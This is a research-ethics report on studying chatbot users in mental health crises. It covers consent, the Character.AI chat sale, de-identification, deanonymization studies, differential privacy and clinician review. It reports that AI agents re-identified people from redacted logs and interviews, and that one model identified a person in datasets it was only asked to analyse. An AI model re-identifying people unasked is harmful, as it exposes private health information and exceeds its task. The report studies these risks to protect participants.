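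US bankruptcy law gives some protection in this situation. If a company's policy forbids the transfer of personal information, a judge must hear from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court, and consider whether the sale would break other laws before the company can sell the information. The protection is weaker if the policy allows transfers, as Character Technologies argued its policy did.

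The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman on 27 October. The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). But on 18 November the US Trustee appointed Lucy L. Thomson as ombudsman, as Jones notes. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, announced on 30 November that the ombudsman would report to the court before any assets were sold, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

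By then the company had signed a $10 million contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm created three days earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the contract required a court order allowing the chats to move without anyone's further consent. Character Technologies made promises about user privacy in the contract, but these expired when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy rules for the period after that.

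Forty-two attorneys general objected, warning that the buyer could resell the chats and ignore requests to delete them. They asked the court to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. Sydney Saubestre of the digital rights group CDT was less pessimistic about the law. She told Smalley that the old privacy policy would bind the buyer until users agreed to change it. The court may have to settle this disagreement in its order, which is a reason for users not to rely on a privacy policy.

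Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a higher bid worth over $32 million, Character.ai reported on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer will receive adults' chats but not the accounts and data of under-18s, whose exclusion is a real success for the objectors. The sale still needs the court's approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete it around 31 December.

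The company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, and says the chats are moving so that users can keep their accounts and histories. This is reasonable, since many users would be upset to lose them. But excluding minors may miss children who gave a false age when they signed up. The sale also includes the AI models, and the company has acknowledged training its models on users' chats.

If a university had made the winning bid, it would have owned one of the best datasets in the world for studying these harms, but no user would have agreed to the research. Even when researchers possess chats lawfully, possession is a poor substitute for the users' consent.

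### Insolvency, resale and training

A consent form should state that it can't control what a bankruptcy court does with a company's original logs. It can control the research copy, which an independent body should hold along with the codes that link chats to surveys or health records. The company's contract with that body should state that the company owns none of this material. Otherwise the company could end up with a list of which users have a psychiatric diagnosis, and a future buyer could acquire it.

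The consent form should rule out any sale of the research data. If the body that holds the data closes, it should delete them or pass them to another research body on the same terms, after telling participants and giving them time to withdraw.

Researchers should ask separately for consent to train models on the chats, because training is hard to undo. Jones notes that a model may retain personal information from its training data, so deleting the chats doesn't prove that the information is gone. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data. In 2022, WW International had to destroy models built with data from young children. But this remedy applies only after something has gone wrong. By default, nobody should be allowed to train a commercial model on donated chats. A team that wants to train a small program to detect delusions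 for its own study should ask for permission and explain what will happen to the program afterwards.

### Subpoenas and the police

In the United States, a Certificate of Confidentiality protects research data against subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issues one automatically for research it funds that collects identifiable, sensitive information. Other researchers can apply for one.

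Researchers with a certificate must refuse to hand over a participant's identifiable data in any federal, state or local legal proceeding unless the participant consents. This rule covers criminal cases, divorces and lawsuits against a chatbot company. The protection is permanent and extends to copies that other researchers receive.

A US certificate does not exempt researchers from laws that require them to report certain things, such as child abuse, and a foreign court may not recognize it. Researchers who plan to call for help when someone is in immediate danger should get participants' consent to this at the start.

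The certificate's largest gap is that it covers only the research data. The company still has the original log, and the user may have a copy on their phone. Police or lawyers who can't get a chat from the researchers may still get it from the company or the user, so it would be false to tell participants in the consent form that "nobody can obtain your chats."

### What the consent form should contain

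One of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees complained that privacy policies run to about 18 pages. A usable form would begin with a single page in plain language, followed by the details and a few questions to check that the person has understood. Its main contents would be:

| Subject | What the form should tell or ask the participant |
|---|---|
| Chats | Which months and products the study covers, whether it includes images and saved memories, and how to remove conversations before sharing them |
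| Readers | Whether software, researchers or clinicians will read the chats, and where they will do it |
| Publication | Whether the team may quote from the chats, as a separate choice |
| Other people | How the team will protect relatives and friends whom the participant wrote about |
| Health records | Exactly which records the team wants, as a separate choice |
| Illness | Whether to continue, pause or delete the data if the participant can no longer decide, and whom to contact |
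| Death | Whether the research may continue, and who may decide about new uses |
| Danger | When someone would act on signs of immediate danger, and whether anyone is checking for them |
| Leaving | How to withdraw, and the date after which the results can't change |
| Ownership | Who holds the research copy, a ban on selling it, and what happens if its holder or the chatbot company closes |
| Training | A ban on training commercial models, and a separate choice about research tools |
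| Courts and police | What a Certificate of Confidentiality protects, and that it does not cover the company's copy |

### When a waiver is defensible

The case for not asking each user's consent is clearest in studies like those in Anthropic's pilot, where software reads the chats and researchers receive only categories and counts. Asking hundreds of thousands of people for consent would add little protection, and the refusals could bias the results. The company should still announce the study and let users opt out.

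Consent is harder to settle for a study that checks how many people in crisis a company's detection system misses. Clinicians would have to read chats from people the system did not flag, and people who hide their distress may be especially likely to decline an invitation. A waiver of consent could be justified if the team had first tried the study with volunteers and shown that they differed too much from other users. Software should then remove names before the clinicians see the chats, and the clinicians should read as little as possible, in a secure research environment. Some ethics boards would still reasonably decide that the study poses more than minimal risk.

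A waiver is much harder to defend for studies that read people's full chat histories over many months or link their chats to health records. Those studies reveal far more about each person, and researchers can ask a cohort for consent at the start. Researchers should never use a waiver to publish quotations from private chats or to train a commercial model.

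## How far can a conversation be de-identified?

People who agree to take part in a study may still not want the researchers to know who they are. De-identification means removing or altering details so that a record can't easily be traced to a person. This is fairly simple for a table of ages and test results but much harder for conversations, because the details that identify people are often the ones that explain what happened to them.

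### One message in three steps

Suppose a woman sends this invented message to her chatbot:

> I'm Maya Lindqvist, 34, the only night pharmacist at St Brendan's in Harwick. Dr Osei doubled my sertraline on 3 March, and since the 6th I've barely slept. You were right that the numbers on the labels are messages from my brother Tom, who drowned at the weir last August. Tonight I feel ready to join him.

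The table shows what happens as software removes more and more detail.

| Step | The message afterwards | What could still identify her | What a clinician loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove names and places | I'm NAME, 34, the only night pharmacist at HOSPITAL in TOWN. NAME doubled my sertraline on 3 March, and since the 6th I've barely slept. You were right that the numbers on the labels are messages from my brother NAME, who drowned at PLACE last August. Tonight I feel ready to join him. | Her job, and any news report of the drowning that mentions his family | Almost nothing |
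| Generalise dates and jobs | I'm NAME, in my thirties, and I work nights in healthcare. NAME doubled my sertraline this spring, and I've barely slept since. You were right that the numbers on the labels are messages from my brother NAME, who drowned last year. Tonight I feel ready to join him. | The drowned brother and the night work, for anyone who knows her | The three days between the higher dose and the lost sleep |
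| Replace details with substitutes | I'm Anna Berg, in my thirties, and I work nights in a warehouse. My doctor doubled my sertraline this spring, and I've barely slept since. You were right that the numbers on the parcels are messages from my sister Eva, who died in a crash last year. Tonight I feel ready to join her. | The order of events and her way of writing, for her family or her doctor | Her access to medicines at work, and how her brother died |

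The three days matter because antidepressants occasionally set off mania, and sleeplessness soon after a dose increase is a reason to suspect it. Her access to medicines matters for judging how much danger she was in. By the last step, the message is much safer to share, but a clinician could easily misread it.

Researchers can avoid some of this damage by moving all the dates in a person's log by the same random number of days, which preserves the gaps between events. But a remark about an election or a storm can still reveal the true dates, and researchers studying a model update need those dates.

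A full log makes the problem worse. Over a year, Maya might also mention her flat, a cousin's wedding and a complaint against her manager. None of these details would identify her on its own, but few people would match all of them.

### How well does the software work?

Mehta and colleagues cleaned their donated logs with Microsoft Presidio, a free tool for finding personal details. Presidio looks for text with a recognisable pattern, such as an email address or phone number. It also uses a language-processing model that labels words as people, places or organisations. Presidio gives each possible identifier a confidence score, which nearby words such as "call me on" can raise. It then masks or replaces the ones it accepts.

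How much Presidio misses depends heavily on the text. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026) tested it on more than 10,000 customer-service dialogues containing made-up names, addresses and account numbers. Presidio missed 44% of these identifiers. Language models running on the team's own computers missed only 1%, but the team had instructed them to replace every number, including dates. Replacing every number in Maya's log could remove the timing of her dose.

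Presidio did better on maths tutoring sessions, missing 22–25% of identifiers according to *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026). But only about a quarter of the items it flagged were identifiers, because it also flagged mathematical notation as personal data.

Presidio did worst in a test with artificial texts in 25 languages. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that it missed 93% of the most sensitive details, a category that includes health, religion and dates of birth. Two large language models missed 23–26%. The test puts Presidio at a disadvantage because the tool mainly looks for names and numbers, but crisis conversations do contain health details.

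Even software that misses few identifiers is likely to leave some in a long log. If it catches 99% of identifiers and a log contains 200 of them, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. WildChat's creators filtered it for personal details before releasing it, yet *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) reports phone numbers in 0.41% of WildChat conversations. Some of those numbers may belong to businesses or be fictional.

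### What the law counts as anonymous

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify records. Researchers often use its standards as a benchmark for other data.

**Safe Harbor** requires an organisation to remove a fixed list of 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most places smaller than a state, all dates except the year, phone numbers, email addresses and account numbers. The list also covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The last kind is any other unique number, characteristic or code. The organisation must also not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone.

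Safe Harbor is easy to apply and check, but it was written for medical records. It would remove Maya's name, her town and the date of her new dose. "The only night pharmacist" might fall under its catch-all for other unique identifiers. Her mention of a brother who drowned last year probably would not, although a neighbour could recognise her from it.

**Expert determination** suits conversations better. A qualified expert must find only a very small risk that the expected recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. Because the test depends on who will receive the data, an expert could approve a log for use inside a locked-down system but reject it for publication.

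The EU's test is stricter. Under the GDPR, data are anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and available technology. European regulators advised in 2014 that anonymization should also prevent anyone from singling out one person's record, linking two records about the same person, or inferring new facts about them. A log that follows one user for a year fails the linking test because researchers need to know that all the conversations belong to the same person.

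The EU's highest court softened this somewhat in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. It held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. That could help a researcher who receives only coded survey answers, but it helps much less with conversations, since the text itself may contain enough to identify the person.

### Can someone still find the writer?

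In August 2006, the internet company AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Two *New York Times* reporters soon identified one user from her searches alone. Identifying her took skilled people and a good deal of work, which protected most of the other users.

Language models have removed much of that protection. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave 40 of the AOL histories to an AI agent that could search the web, and they confirmed 10 identities. They had chosen histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, so 10 in 40 is not an estimate of the rate for AOL users in general.

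Ko and colleagues argue that conversations reveal more than searches because the chatbot asks questions. A search for "knee pain" reveals little, but a chatbot may ask how the injury happened, leading the user to say when and where. The team also gave the agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked. The agent correctly named one person, and the team could confirm this because the logs came from a group of at most 12 people.

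Most of the other evidence comes from interviews. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 redacted interviews with professionals about how they use AI, 125 of them with scientists. A month later, in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) judged that their agent had named nine of 33 scientists correctly and two wrongly.

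Scientists are easy to identify because they describe work they have published. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and matched only 43, or 3.4%. Someone in a mental health crisis may have published nothing, but an obituary, a court record or their own social media posts could also identify them.

Lermen and colleagues also tested 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. After they removed the direct identifiers from each profile, the agent still named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. All 338 had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably less careful than people who want to stay anonymous. The low price also matters legally, because cost is a factor in the EU's test.

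To examine how much de-identification helps, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit. They then had 12 combinations of models and settings try to name the people behind 143 of the interviews. For each of the 143, at least one combination had already named the person.

| What the researchers did to the transcripts | Average share identified |
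|---|---|
| Nothing beyond removing direct identifiers | 75.1% |
| Masked names and places with Presidio | 62.0% |
| Masked them and paraphrased the text | 45.9% |
| Removed passages that a specially trained model picked out as risky | 35.1% |
| Replaced true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

At least one of the 12 models could still identify the right person in 85.3% of the transcripts de-identified with Presidio. Using false details was the most effective way to prevent identification, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. The people in this test had all made themselves easy to find, so the percentages would probably be much lower for ordinary users, and the ranking of the methods is more useful than the exact figures.

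Mistaken matches can also do harm. When the right name appeared in the search results but the model chose wrongly, it named another specific person 81.6% of the time. If the same thing happened with a crisis log, people could come to believe that someone who had never used the chatbot had been psychotic.

An attacker who already has some of a person's chats doesn't need a web search to identify others. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) compared unnamed conversations with earlier ones from known users. They correctly linked at least one conversation for up to about 10% of WildChat users, and for 50–75% of about 30 programmers using coding assistants. To get these results, they accepted wrong matches for up to 10% of the users who had no earlier chats on file. Rewriting the text in a different style gave little protection.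 The chatbot company is the organisation most likely to have someone's earlier chats, which is a good reason to deny it access to research copies that include health records.

Relatives and clinicians can recognise people without any software. *Anonpsy* (2026) tested rewritten psychiatric case histories on psychiatrists and reports a case in which both rewritten versions still reminded them of the original patient, although neither contained explicit identifiers.

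An attacker can also learn something private without knowing the person's name. Wen and Li cite earlier work in which language models inferred people's location, occupation and income from clues spread across several messages. Some traits are harder to infer, such as depressive symptoms, which Sehgal and colleagues' models could barely detect.

A research team could identify someone by accident. Ko and colleagues asked models to analyse pairs of small artificial datasets that had one person in common. Claude 4.5 identified that person in 70–80% of trials and GPT-5 in 0–25%, though neither was asked to. Telling Claude to protect privacy cut its average rate from 77% to 7%. Researchers who use AI agents to analyse chat logs should tell them to protect privacy and cut off their access to the web.

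### Publishing counts instead of conversations

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by publishing only totals. A common safeguard is to leave out any group below a minimum size, as Anthropic's research tool does.

A minimum group size works less well when researchers publish many overlapping tables. Suppose the minimum is 20. One table reports 21 users with delusions in a town, and another reports 20 after leaving out everyone over 60. Both groups meet the minimum, but anyone can subtract the second count from the first and learn that one user over 60 had delusions.

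Differential privacy, which Facebook used for its link data, guards against this by adding random noise. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular person. A method *M* for producing results is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

This means nobody can learn much from the result about whether any one person was in the data. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection. With *ε* = 0.1, adding or removing a person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1.

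For a simple count, the usual method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. If each user can change the count by at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of

√2 × 1/*ε* = √2 × 1/0.1 ≈ 14

At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a sample of 10,000 users would contain about seven flagged people, and a sample of one million would contain about 700. The noise is between −30 and 30 95% of the time. The published figure for the smaller sample would therefore usually be between −23 and 37, and it would be negative about a quarter of the time. For the larger sample, it would usually be between 670 and 730, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

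Researchers could set *ε* to 1, which would reduce the standard deviation to 1.4 and make the count of seven usable. But one person's data could then change the probability of a result by a factor of 2.7. The privacy loss also adds up, so 20 separate counts at *ε* = 0.1 have a combined *ε* of up to 2.

If researchers counted conversations instead of counting each user once, and one person could contribute 250 conversations, the standard deviation of the noise at *ε* = 0.1 would rise to about 3,500.

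Differential privacy can't make a single transcript safe to read, because it hides any one person's effect on a result, and everything in a transcript is about one person.

### Synthetic conversations

Another option is to share artificial conversations modelled on real ones. Min and colleagues went further than most to make them realistic, giving their simulated users facts and habits of speech from the 22 donated histories. Reviewers who didn't know which messages were real judged 87.9% of the simulated messages and 88.0% of the real ones faithful to the description of the person.

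That is impressive, but the reviewers were judging whether a message suited a character, not whether the person would have written it. About one in six of the extracted facts was not faithful to the source. The researchers wrote the crises themselves and inserted them halfway through, so nobody could use these conversations to learn how a crisis begins. The team created 1,584 simulated users by varying tone and health knowledge, but based them all on the same 22 people. If none of the 22 had a particular rare reaction to a chatbot, no simulated user is likely to have it.

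Synthetic conversations can still identify real people. If one retells the story of Maya's brother, her family could recognise it. Synthetic conversations are best for testing software and training staff before a team gets access to real logs.

### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

A copyright lawsuit has tested de-identification on a much larger scale. The *New York Times* and other publishers accuse OpenAI of training ChatGPT on their articles, which they say it then reproduces. They wanted conversation logs to see how often this happens. According to OpenAI's first objection to handing over the logs (OpenAI, 2025), the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. The two sides eventually agreed on 20 million.

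In October, however, OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work. The publishers wanted all 20 million. They estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their claims, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations.

OpenAI set out its case most fully in a filing that December (OpenAI, 2025). It argued that its de-identification process removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but was not designed to remove private information such as medical details or finances. It cited the AOL release as proof that people could still be identified. It also accused the *Times* of a double standard, because the newspaper had resisted disclosing its own ChatGPT logs. For the conversations unrelated to the articles, OpenAI proposed using automated classifiers to show how people use ChatGPT.

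The counterargument was that ordinary conversations mattered too, because OpenAI's defence relied partly on the many uses of ChatGPT that have nothing to do with news, and the publishers wanted to test that defence. The law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider points out that if one side controls the search, the other may be unable to check whether it is complete. Researchers with only aggregate access have the same difficulty.

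Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample in November 2025. She considered users' privacy concerns sincere but relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order restricting how the parties could use the data. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, ruling that she did not have to choose the least intrusive method. He also rejected a comparison with an earlier case about secret wiretaps, because ChatGPT users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

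According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein found that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. That seems fair for a lawsuit. But OpenAI was right that a conversation can still be private after the user's name is removed, though the company also had an obvious interest in limiting the evidence against it.

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and hiding its search tools for two years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also alleged that the sample, which OpenAI had handed over in December, was too heavily redacted to use, as Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. An OpenAI engineer had allegedly testified that the company already had a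 set of about 78 million anonymised conversations for internal use.

OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). The copyright case itself was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling on 2 November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

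OpenAI prepared 20 million conversations within months in this case, so it can't easily tell researchers that de-identifying a few thousand people's logs is impossible. But if the allegation about redactions is true, researchers would need to check a sample of the cleaned text before relying on it.

The order is otherwise an imperfect precedent. Researchers have no equivalent to the publishers' right to evidence for a lawsuit. Stein was deciding only whether Wang had made a clear error, not whether the arrangement was the best way to protect users. A court can punish lawyers who break a protective order, but researchers would have to accept similar restrictions by contract. Unlike the lawyers, researchers also need to publish.

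The sample of 20 million conversations, drawn from tens of billions, also exposes less about each person than a year-long log would, because it contains very little of most people's histories. A copyright expert can compare passages of text without knowing anything about the user's health, but a mental health researcher needs the details that OpenAI said its process left in.

### Treating long logs as personal data

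Careful de-identification is still worth doing, because it prevents casual recognition and reduces the harm from a leak. But a log that covers months of someone's life can't be reliably anonymized without ruining it. Such logs should be treated as personal data even after de-identification, so the GDPR's rules on legal grounds, security and people's rights still apply.

The risk also grows with time. In Wen and Li's 143 unmasked transcripts, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42.0% of the people and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95.1%. Model size may explain part of that gap, but researchers can't take back a published log when a better model arrives. Mehta and colleagues sensibly plan to release their labels for each message without the text, even though they had already cleaned the logs with Presidio.

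Part of the protection must therefore come from controls on who uses a log, where and for what. If researchers can read Maya's messages only in a secure research environment without web access, and their contract bans them from identifying her, software can remove her name and town but keep the three-day gap between her higher dose and her lost sleep.

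## What should clinicians do in this research?

In this research, clinicians help define what counts as a symptom, judge whether a record shows one, decide what to do when someone may be in danger, and recruit and follow patients. Even if software records that Maya lost sleep three days after her dose was raised, a clinician is needed to see why that timing matters.

One person shouldn't do all four tasks. A psychiatrist who has treated a patient is well placed to confirm the diagnosis, but is a poor choice to rate that patient's chats because they already know what happened next.

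### Deciding what counts

Suppose a user writes, "The angel told me to leave my job." He may be psychotic, but he may instead belong to a church where people often talk this way, be drafting a novel, or be joking. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual does not treat a belief as a delusion if it is ordinary in the person's culture or religion, but a rater who has only the text may not know the user's culture or religion.

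Mehta and colleagues counted a message as delusional if the writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible. They excluded figurative, hypothetical, fictional and joking statements. The definition is sensible but doesn't mention faith, so two careful raters could still disagree about whether a message about an angel is delusional.

Fiction is the most difficult case because users can come to believe it. Moore and colleagues describe a participant who began by writing stories with a chatbot and became convinced that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. Researchers who excluded all fiction would miss how that belief began. They would also miss users who disguise their own troubles as a character's.

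Labeling fiction is better than deleting it, and it is better to have a clinician read the conversations from the surrounding weeks, because what people do outside the story is often the best evidence of what they believe. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study decided to notify space agencies about a way to see into the future, which is unlikely to have been part of a writing exercise.

Clinicians usually can't diagnose a psychotic disorder from a chat log, even if its messages are labeled accurately, because they also need to know how long the symptoms have lasted, how the person is coping, and whether drugs or another illness could explain them. Studies should therefore report separately the content of individual messages, whether months of messages suggest a delusional episode, and whether someone who examined the person made a diagnosis.

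### How to judge a record

In clinical adjudication, trained clinicians follow a written protocol to decide whether a record shows a given symptom or event. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) describes a good model for this. Six clinicians at Spring Health, a US mental health company, rated 90 simulated conversations between suicidal users and chatbots.

After training, a psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation independently. They used a 30-item form and did not know which chatbot had written the replies. The team recalculated the raters' agreement after every 30 conversations, in case they were drifting from the definitions.

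The form produced five safety ratings per conversation, or 450 in all. The three clinicians agreed on 336 of these and split two to one on 113. On the remaining one, all three gave different answers, and the team used the psychologist's rating.

Raters working with real logs also shouldn't know the software's score, each other's answers or, as far as possible, what later happened to the user. Moore and colleagues' reviewers knew that the software had flagged every message they checked for suicidal thoughts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Mixing in unflagged messages would have reduced this risk.

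A majority vote can reasonably settle disagreements about a chatbot's replies, but it can hide real doubt about a person's state of mind. Moore and colleagues' reviewers discussed each disagreement until they resolved it. Discussion catches careless errors, but reviewers may defer to a senior colleague. A safer procedure is to keep both original ratings, ask a third clinician to decide, and allow "cannot tell" as an answer. The researchers can then run the analysis twice, counting the uncertain records first as cases and then as non-cases, and should report if the conclusion changes.

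### How much do clinicians agree?

The 71–77% agreement that OpenAI reported in October 2025 came from psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot replies. OpenAI called this "fair" reliability, but the percentage includes agreement by luck, which kappa removes:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is how often the raters agreed and *p*<sub>e</sub> is how often they would have agreed by chance. If two clinicians agree on 74% of replies, the middle of OpenAI's range, and each approves half of the replies, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.48. If each approves 80%, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.19. OpenAI's post doesn't include enough information to tell which kappa is closer to the real one.

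Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues report in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that their experts' majority view matched an automated judge in 83.3% of the cases reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667. The table compares these results with others. Alpha is similar to kappa and uses the same scale.

| Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians working with OpenAI | Whether a chatbot's reply was desirable | 71–77%, not corrected for chance |
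| Bentley's clinicians | How safely a chatbot behaved | Alpha 0.77 |
| Experts and an automated judge (Archiwaranguprok and colleagues) | Whether a chatbot showed a given behaviour | 83.3%, kappa 0.667 |
| Mehta and colleagues' human raters | Whether a chatbot's message endorsed a delusion | Kappa 0.60 |
| Mehta and colleagues' human raters | Whether a user's message endorsed a delusion | Kappa 0.53 |
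| Morrin and colleagues' raters | Whether a written report clearly described delusions | Kappa 0.52 |

Raters seem to agree more about chatbots than about people, although the tasks differ too much for a strict ranking. This is plausible, because a chatbot's reply is entirely in the transcript, while most of the evidence about a user's mind is outside it. Bentley's figure may overstate the method's reliability, because no conversation exceeded 20 turns or 4,000 words. Clinicians judging a year of messages will probably agree less.

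Bentley also tested an automated judge, whose alpha against the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. This doesn't show that the judge outperformed the clinicians, because a consensus smooths out individual raters' errors and is therefore easier to match than another individual's ratings. The result does suggest that software can do much of the routine scoring of chatbots' replies, leaving clinicians more time for the users' messages.

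More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's open test of chatbots' replies, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news item, reports that the experts came from 22 countries and wrote 5,262 weighted scoring criteria for 1,215 synthetic conversations, or about four per conversation.

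The experts therefore did much of their work in advance by deciding what a good reply should contain. OpenAI can then apply the test to each new model, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists the test among the health evaluations for those models. Researchers could write criteria for a delusional episode in the same way. But synthetic users have no real illness to detect, so the benchmark can't show how well a clinician recognises psychosis in a log.

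Clinicians can also help find relevant records in a mixed collection. For *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), clinicians helped identify 610 mental health conversations in HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI test that had no labels for medical specialties.

### Why automated flags need checking

Clinicians need to check a company's flags by hand because of the false alarms that OpenAI warned about. Suppose 700 of a million users (0.07%) are psychotic or manic, and a program catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). The program would correctly flag 630 people and wrongly flag about 10,000.

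- It correctly flags 0.90 × 700 = 630 people.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 999,300 = 9,993 people.
- The share of correct flags is 630 / (630 + 9,993) = 5.9%.

Only about six in 100 flags are correct. This program would flag more than 1% of users, so if OpenAI's own system flags only 0.07%, it must be better at clearing healthy users. False flags are still a problem in practice. When Moore and colleagues tested their software on 280 randomly chosen messages, a majority of the human reviewers agreed with only 19 of its 49 flags.

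Suppose each clinician who reviews the flagged logs recognises 90% of the true cases, rejects 95% of the false flags, takes 15 minutes per log, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Procedure | People kept as cases | Correct | Share correct | Clinicians' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 10,623 | 630 | 6% | 0 |
| One clinician reads every flagged log | 1,067 | 567 | 53% | 2,656 |
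| A second clinician rereads only the logs that the first kept | 535 | 510 | 95% | 2,922 |
| Two clinicians read every flagged log, and a third settles disagreements | 685 | 612 | 89% | 5,577 |

A single reading isn't enough, since nearly half of the remaining cases would still be false. Rereading only the logs that the first clinician kept is the most efficient option for a study that compares cases with controls, because it takes just 266 more hours and leaves few false cases. But it loses 120 of the 630 people the software had correctly flagged, so full double reading is better for estimating how common the problem is. None of these procedures finds the 70 people the software missed, so clinicians must also read some unflagged logs.

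The table is optimistic in two ways. Clinicians' mistakes aren't independent, because a convincing piece of role-play may fool all of them. And 15 minutes is only enough time to read the flagged messages and some context. The 19 logs in Moore and colleagues' study averaged about 20,600 messages, so reading one log at ten seconds a message would take about 57 hours.

Better software would save more time than any change to the protocol. If the program cleared 99.9% of unaffected users instead of 99%, it would flag 1,629 people, and reading each person's conversations once would take about 407 hours.

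### When someone may be in danger

If a researcher reads in a chatbot log that the user plans to kill himself on Friday, the right response depends mainly on the date of that Friday and whether anyone can reach him.

Researchers in a live study receive messages within hours or days and usually know who sent them, while those in a retrospective study may read messages months or years after they were sent. One person in Moore and colleagues' study died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so nobody reading the log afterwards could have helped.

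| Record | Who could reach the person | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Message from a live study | The study's clinician, using contact details given at enrolment | Call the same day |
| Recently donated log | The study's clinician, or the group that passed on the log | Check the date, and call if the danger may be current |
| Recent company log with a code instead of a name | The company, or whoever else can match the code to an account | Send them the code and the date at once, without trying to identify the user |
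| Old log | Often nobody | Ask the study's clinician to review it, but don't treat it as an emergency |

The Human Line Project had identifiers removed from the logs it passed to Moore and colleagues. The researchers would probably have had to go through the group to contact the people who donated those logs. Every study should have an agreed way to contact donors before anyone reads a message.

A workable protocol has five steps:

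1. The reader stops and alerts the clinician on call, who must be available whenever anyone is reading live data.
2. The clinician checks the date, reads the surrounding messages for signs of fiction, and looks for a method, a time or a named victim.
3. If the danger may be current, the clinician contacts the person by the route they agreed to.
4. If the person doesn't answer and the danger seems immediate, the clinician calls the emergency contact, a crisis team or the emergency services.
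5. The team records what it did and why, and reports it to the ethics board.

Readers need a rule for which plans count as current. They could count any plan from the past 30 days and any plan for a date that has not yet passed. The 30-day cutoff is arbitrary, but without a set cutoff each reader would choose their own.

A team shouldn't contact everyone its software flags. If a program for detecting suicide plans were as inaccurate as the one in the psychosis example, 94 of every 100 people clinicians called would have no such plan.

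The law gives only partial guidance. Many US states follow some version of *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Some states require the therapist to act and others only permit it. These rules mostly concern clinicians and their own patients, so a researcher who reads a stranger's log usually has no such duty, though a clinician who has assessed a participant may.

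A patient's risk of suicide generally falls under the clinician's ordinary duty of care, not under *Tarasoff*. In the United Kingdom, professional guidance allows doctors to break confidentiality to protect others from death or serious harm.

If US researchers hold a Certificate of Confidentiality, a state law that permits but does not require a warning may not be enough to let them disclose information without the participant's consent.

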